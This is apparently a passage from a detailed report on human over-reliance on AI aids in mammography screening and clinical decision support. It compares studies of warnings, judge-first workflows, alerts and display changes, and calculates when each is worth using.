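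Their reasons were practical. For part of the study, the AI viewer lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images of an examination at once and is useful for suspicious cases. Notes made in different viewers also did not display well together when radiologists met to discuss a case, so using the same viewer as colleagues was easier. The researchers had not expected this behaviour and learned about it from feedback sessions with radiologists and the vendor. They had to change their analysis because the examinations read without AI included a larger share of the suspicious ones.

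It is hard to say how many alerts radiologists missed in this way. In the control group, 3,140 examinations met the threshold for an alert that nobody saw, but some radiologists rarely used the AI viewer, so not all of these were cases of switching. In the AI group, 1,726 examinations met the threshold without an alert appearing. The software shows no alert when the radiologist has already judged the examination suspicious, so not all of these were cases of switching either.

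Every radiologist who used the AI viewer had received training on the tags and alerts. A warning or more training would probably have done little to stop them switching to another viewer for difficult cases, because they had good reasons to prefer it. Adding the missing zoom and making the viewers work together seems a better remedy.

Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 MASAI report gives the share of readings in which radiologists turned on the marks early. If many did, some of the trial's readings were closer to concurrent reading than to a judge-first workflow.

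### Why neither study isolates reliance

Neither MASAI nor PRAIM can show how much the workflow affected reliance. MASAI's AI group differed from its control group in the number of readers, the risk scores, the delayed marks and the instruction about the highest-risk women, any of which could have contributed to the result. PRAIM combined the tags and alerts, and radiologists chose when to use them. In both programmes, an accurate AI might have produced similar gains even if its marks had been visible from the start.

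Cancer detection can also rise while clinicians over-rely on the AI, as the earlier worked example showed. To measure the effect of the workflow, researchers would have to randomly assign examinations to have the same AI's marks shown early or late, then report the results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the MASAI researchers are still studying how AI influences radiologists, and are running the AI on mammograms from the control group to do so. Because the trial was randomised, cancers with low AI scores should be about equally common in both groups. If radiologists who saw the scores found fewer of these cancers, omission errors would be one likely explanation. However, most low-scoring examinations in the AI group had only one reader, which could also explain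 the difference, so this analysis alone could not show that omission errors were the cause.

Some programmes avoid the problem at the first reading by not showing radiologists the AI output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. The AI acted as an independent third reader and could send an examination to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) tested a similar arrangement in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, with the AI as an additional reader that flagged cases for review.

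In this design the AI cannot make radiologists search less carefully, because they do not know what it found. They could still over-rely on it when they discuss the flagged cases, but the AI can only add cases to that discussion. The main drawback is cost, since every examination still needs two human readers. In MASAI, much of AI's appeal was that most cases no longer needed a second reader.

### Alerts and a near-hard stop in prescribing

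Hospitals have much longer experience with warnings in prescribing software, which interrupts clinicians when, for example, they order two drugs that interact dangerously. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), extensive research has found that clinicians ignore many of these warnings, especially those they consider clinically unimportant. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) attributes the modest results of earlier software for preventing drug interactions to clinicians' low response to its alerts.

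Clinicians learn to dismiss prescribing alerts when too many of them seem unimportant, even though each alert concerns a particular patient and appears at the moment of decision. A general warning in a detection aid's manual has neither advantage, so it should be even less effective.

Strom's group also ran a randomised trial of a stronger measure, the near-hard stop, with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. A near-hard stop blocks an order unless the clinician takes an extra step, usually calling the pharmacy. The trial used it for orders that would combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the two can be hazardous together. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

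According to Penn Medicine, the university health system where Strom worked, clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2% of alerts with the near-hard stop, compared with 13.5% in the control group, which followed standard practice. Even with the near-hard stop, clinicians still reordered the drug after 43% of alerts. The trial did not separate the effect of the block from that of the message, so the message may account for part of the change.

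The university's review board halted the trial after about six months because the near-hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine says that none of the patients came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the measure "actually hurt people".

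The near-hard stop produced 194 alerts, and the difference between the groups suggests that it changed about 85 orders. There was roughly one delayed patient for every 21 changed orders, so delays were not especially rare compared with the benefit. Whether the delays outweigh the benefit depends on how much harm the drug combination would have caused in the other patients, which a count of reorders does not measure.

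### How far this carries over to detection aids

The trial shows that a forced step can change clinicians' behaviour in ordinary work, even where they often ignore warnings. It also shows that a rule that is right for most patients can harm the exceptions. In breast screening, requiring radiologists to read the images before they see the AI's marks adds little risk of this kind, because the short delay does not hold up urgent treatment. A delay could matter for a patient with a collapsed lung in an emergency department, so a hard stop there would need a quick override. Clinicians in a hurry might then use the override for patients who are not urgent.

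The prescribing trial is less informative about over-reliance, because its alert made clinicians follow the computer's advice more often. PRAIM's safety net also pushes clinicians towards the computer's advice. Both are evidence that a well-timed interruption can reduce under-reliance. Making clinicians question the computer when it is wrong is harder to automate, because a detection aid cannot raise an alert about a lesion it has failed to find, whereas prescribing software can detect that an order combines two particular drugs.

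A forced step to prevent omission errors therefore has to apply to every examination, or to a type of examination where the aid is known to be weak. The step would then occur much more often than the alerts that worked. In the prescribing trial, 8,826 prescriptions triggered 342 alerts, or about 4%, and PRAIM's alerts were rarer still. Clinicians who have to complete the step for hundreds of readings a week are more likely to give token first answers.

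Hospitals could check for token answers using records the software may already keep. The time between opening an examination and turning on the AI marks would also show whether radiologists turn them on early. Hospitals would need to include examinations read in other viewers, since an audit of PRAIM's AI viewer alone would have missed the radiologists who switched to another viewer before reading the difficult cases.

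## Comparing the size of the effects across studies

The measured effects of warnings, workflow changes and display changes overlap too much for the existing experiments to rank them. No trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to either a written warning or a workflow change. The closest is an experiment with lay people, in which a one-sentence disclaimer did at least as well as two more elaborate measures on one task, and none of the three clearly helped on the other.

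### A disclaimer tested against two other measures

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 US adults online. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers prepared the advice beforehand so that bad advice was about as common as good.

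A control group saw the advice with an ordinary explanation. The other participants saw one of three altered versions:

- **Disclaimer.** A sentence after the advice reminded them to verify it and adapt it to their problem.
- **Highlighting.** Red and pink marked the words that the model had been least certain about when it wrote them.
- **Hidden answer.** The advice argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation, so participants had to work it out.

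The three interventions are a written warning, a change to the display and a form of cognitive forcing. A detection aid could similarly hide the exact spot and tell the radiologist only which breast to look at again.

The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version | Followed the advice when it was right | Kept their own answer when it was wrong |
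|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and the hidden answer both made participants significantly more likely to resist wrong advice, but these participants also seemed to follow less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right advice and resisting wrong advice. With it, participants were 1.62 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times in the control group.

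This is encouraging for warnings, but the evidence is limited. The logic result is based on two questions, and it was the only significant improvement in 12 comparisons of this ratio across the two tasks. Bo and colleagues compared each version only with the control group, so the experiment does not show that the disclaimer was better than highlighting or hiding the answer.

None of the three versions significantly changed the accuracy of participants' final answers. The scoring may partly explain this. Only 36% of first answers to the logic questions were right, and the researchers counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance. Participants who kept a wrong first answer could therefore improve the score in the last column without getting more questions right.

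The disclaimer had no clear benefit in the jar task. Participants counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. Those with the disclaimer resisted bad advice 47% of the time, compared with 39% in the control group, and followed good advice 74% of the time, compared with 80%, but neither difference was significant. Hiding the answer reduced the use of good advice to 45%, perhaps because many people did not bother to finish the calculation. It also nearly doubled the time participants spent on the advice relative to their first estimate, while the disclaimer added very little.

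The disclaimer had a larger effect here than the ChatGPT warning had in Kıyak and colleagues' trial with medical students. One likely reason is that there was more over-reliance to reduce. The control group followed wrong advice on the logic questions 56% of the time, whereas the medical students changed only about 15% of their diagnoses.

The disclaimer also seems not to have caused the false reassurance that Kupfer and colleagues found in their hiring experiment. On the logic questions, participants who saw it gained less confidence after following wrong advice than after following right advice. But they saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore it.

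Every participant answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can show what a disclaimer adds to a judge-first workflow, but not whether a disclaimer could replace that workflow.

### Similar experiments in medicine

Two health experiments come close to a direct comparison, but neither provides one. *But it sounded confident* varied the accuracy, tone and disclaimers of medical advice across 15 short scenarios. The researchers did not test every combination, so they could not separate the effect of the disclaimers from those of accuracy and tone. Every participant also saw the scenarios in the same order.

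*Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* had a better design for separating effects. It randomly varied whether a fictitious sepsis prediction tool explained its decision, gave detailed treatment advice and required a signature. A required signature is a forced step, and the same design could easily include a written warning. But the experiment studied trust and threats to professional identity, and people's trust in a tool can change without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

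### What reviews of the evidence add

According to Vicente and Matute, a meta-analysis of human-AI teams by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change the teams' performance. Jackson and colleagues tallied the results of clinical experiments and found them similarly mixed.

An average effect can be near zero because a gain when the AI is wrong offsets a loss when it is right. This seems to have happened with cognitive forcing in the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. A meta-analysis would have to pool the two kinds of case separately to find this pattern.

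*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. With detection aids, checking a mark takes less effort than reading the image unaided, but checking an unmarked image does not.

Sánchez reviews diagnostic error more broadly and concludes that gaps in knowledge contribute to it about as much as cognitive biases do. He reports that measures aimed only at reducing bias have had inconsistent benefits. If he is right, neither a warning nor a required first answer will do much to help a reader who searches carefully but cannot recognise the lesion. However, his review is narrative, and he selected the studies by himself.

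### The main experiments side by side

The table gives the change in percentage points that each measure produced. Positive numbers are improvements. It leaves out experiments that did not report separate results for right and wrong AI output, including Qazi and colleagues' trial of colour signals. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Experiment | Participants | Measure tested | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | Added time |
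|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, Experiment 1 | 175 students | "20% wrong" message | +16 | −2 | One message to read |
| Vicente and Matute, Experiment 2 | 198 online adults | General warning | +12.5 | 0 | One message to read |
| Vicente and Matute, Experiment 3 | 243 online adults | General warning | +3 | −2 | One message to read |
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | 400 online adults in four groups | Disclaimer | +12 | +5 | Very little |
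| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | The same experiment | Highlighting | +18 | −14 | Some |
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | The same experiment | Hidden answer | +19 | −8 | More than highlighting |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 199 online adults | Cognitive forcing | +19 | About −5 | 30 seconds in one of three designs |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists | Judging first | +4 | −2 | None measurable |
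| Bernstein and colleagues | 5 radiologists | Box around the suspicious region | +12 for cancers | Better for cancers | – |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Heatmaps | +2 | +1.5 | – |

The numbers for the logic questions measure how often people handled a disagreement with the AI well, while most of the others measure how often people were correct. The "AI right" figures for Vicente and Matute cover only the hardest samples, and Fogliato and colleagues' figures cover only findings on which experts usually agree.

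In the table, cognitive forcing has the largest gains when the AI is wrong. This is weak evidence that it works best, because every gain above 12.5 points comes from students or adults recruited online. The two rows with more than five clinicians show gains of 4 points or less.

### Measuring the share of the harm removed

A gain of 12 points means more if the AI's errors cost people 15 points than if they cost 40. Where an experiment also measured people without AI, its results can be put on a fairer scale by asking how much of the harm from wrong AI output the measure removed:

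share of harm removed = (correct with the measure − correct with ordinary AI) / (correct without AI − correct with ordinary AI)

All the figures in the next table are for cases where the AI was wrong.

| Measure | Correct without AI | Correct with ordinary AI | Correct with the measure | Share of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning, Experiment 3 | 96% | 65% | 68% | 10% |
| Heatmaps | 73% | 62% | 64% | 19% |
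| Box, cancers only | 97% | 67% | 79% | 41% |
| Cognitive forcing | 49% | 8% | 27% | 46% |

Cognitive forcing and the box now look similar, and the general warning looks weakest. But by the earlier estimate, the same warning removed roughly half of the harm in Vicente and Matute's Experiment 2. One warning on one task therefore produced results at both ends of the table. With that much variation between two nearly identical experiments, differences between measures tested on different tasks are very weak evidence that one measure works better than another.

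### Other reasons the rows do not line up

A measure that makes people ignore the AI does little harm to their performance when they can do the task well alone, as in Vicente and Matute's experiments, but a lot when they cannot. Bo and colleagues' participants did poorly on the logic questions alone, so refusing good advice hurt their performance more. Mammography is probably somewhere in between, since Taib and colleagues' readers, working unaided, found about 71% of the cancers the AI missed.

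The comparison groups also differed. Buçinca and colleagues compared cognitive forcing with advice that people saw immediately, while in Bo and colleagues' experiment even the control group had to answer first. One of the two 19-point gains in the table is therefore the effect of making people think before they accept advice, and the other is the effect of hiding the answer from people who have already thought about the question.

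People also respond differently to the same design. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants made psychiatric judgements of violence risk. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on those judgements, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

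Radiologists may enjoy effortful thinking, since they chose a job that requires it, but any clinician may avoid it near the end of a long list. Experts can also hold on to their first answers more firmly than lay people, as the veterinary radiologists did. Results from online volunteers could therefore overstate how readily clinicians will accept a correct AI mark after judging a case alone.

### How often the AI must be wrong for judging first to pay

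Even a measure with reliable effects both when the aid is right and when it is wrong could help with one aid and do harm with another, because its net effect depends on how often the aid is wrong. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, for example, judging first raised accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 points when the AI was right, for findings on which experts usually agree.

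If the AI is wrong on a share *p* of findings and all errors count equally, judging first improves overall accuracy when

4*p* > 2(1 − *p*)

which is true only if *p* is more than one third.

The AI in the experiment was wrong on about 6% of all findings. At that rate, judging first would add 0.24 points to overall accuracy from the cases the AI gets wrong and subtract 1.88 points from those it gets right, a net loss of about 1.6 points. Judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a third of the time. Few hospitals would buy such an aid, so on this measure judging first would rarely be worthwhile.

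### When a missed finding counts for more

Overall accuracy gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall the same weight, though few patients or radiologists would consider them equally bad. When the two kinds of error are separated, having clinicians make their own judgment before they see the AI's output looks considerably better.

| Veterinary radiologists' errors | Concurrent reading | Judge-first workflow |
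|---|---|---|
| False alarms when the AI was right | 4% | 6% |
| Missed findings when the AI was right | 11% | 8% |
| False alarms when the AI was wrong | 41% | 36% |
| Missed findings when the AI was wrong | 27% | 25% |

Readers who judged first missed fewer findings whether the AI was right or wrong.

Suppose readers assess 1,000 findings and the AI is wrong on 60 of them. The published error rates imply that about 5% of findings were present where the AI was right (47 of 940) and about 20% where it was wrong (12 of 60). Judging first would add about 15 false alarms and prevent between one and two misses. It would be the better workflow if a missed finding were at least nine times as bad as a false alarm.

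The same calculation shows how quickly the break-even point moves as misses count for more.

| One missed finding is as bad as | Judging first pays if the AI is wrong on more than |
|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 28% of findings |
| 5 false alarms | 16% of findings |
| 10 false alarms | 5% of findings |
| 20 false alarms | 0% (it always pays) |

The first row would be one third, as before, but for rounding in the published figures.

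Giving more weight to misses favors judging first here only because these readers missed fewer cancers when they judged first. If radiologists who judged first dismissed many correct marks, as the earlier account of confirmation bias predicts, they would miss more cancers, and the extra weight would count against the workflow. A hospital would therefore need to know how judging first affects misses and false alarms separately.

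These calculations are only an illustration, because the standard errors are too large to support a real threshold. The rough 95% range is from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 13 for the 4-point gain, and from a loss of 5 to a gain of 1 for the 2-point loss. The data would fit a true gain of 8 points and a true loss of 1, in which case judging first would help overall if the AI was wrong on more than 11% of findings. They would also fit a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, in which case the AI would have to be wrong on more than 75%. The reduction in misses from 11% to 8% could also be due to chance, and without it there is much less reason to judge first in this example.
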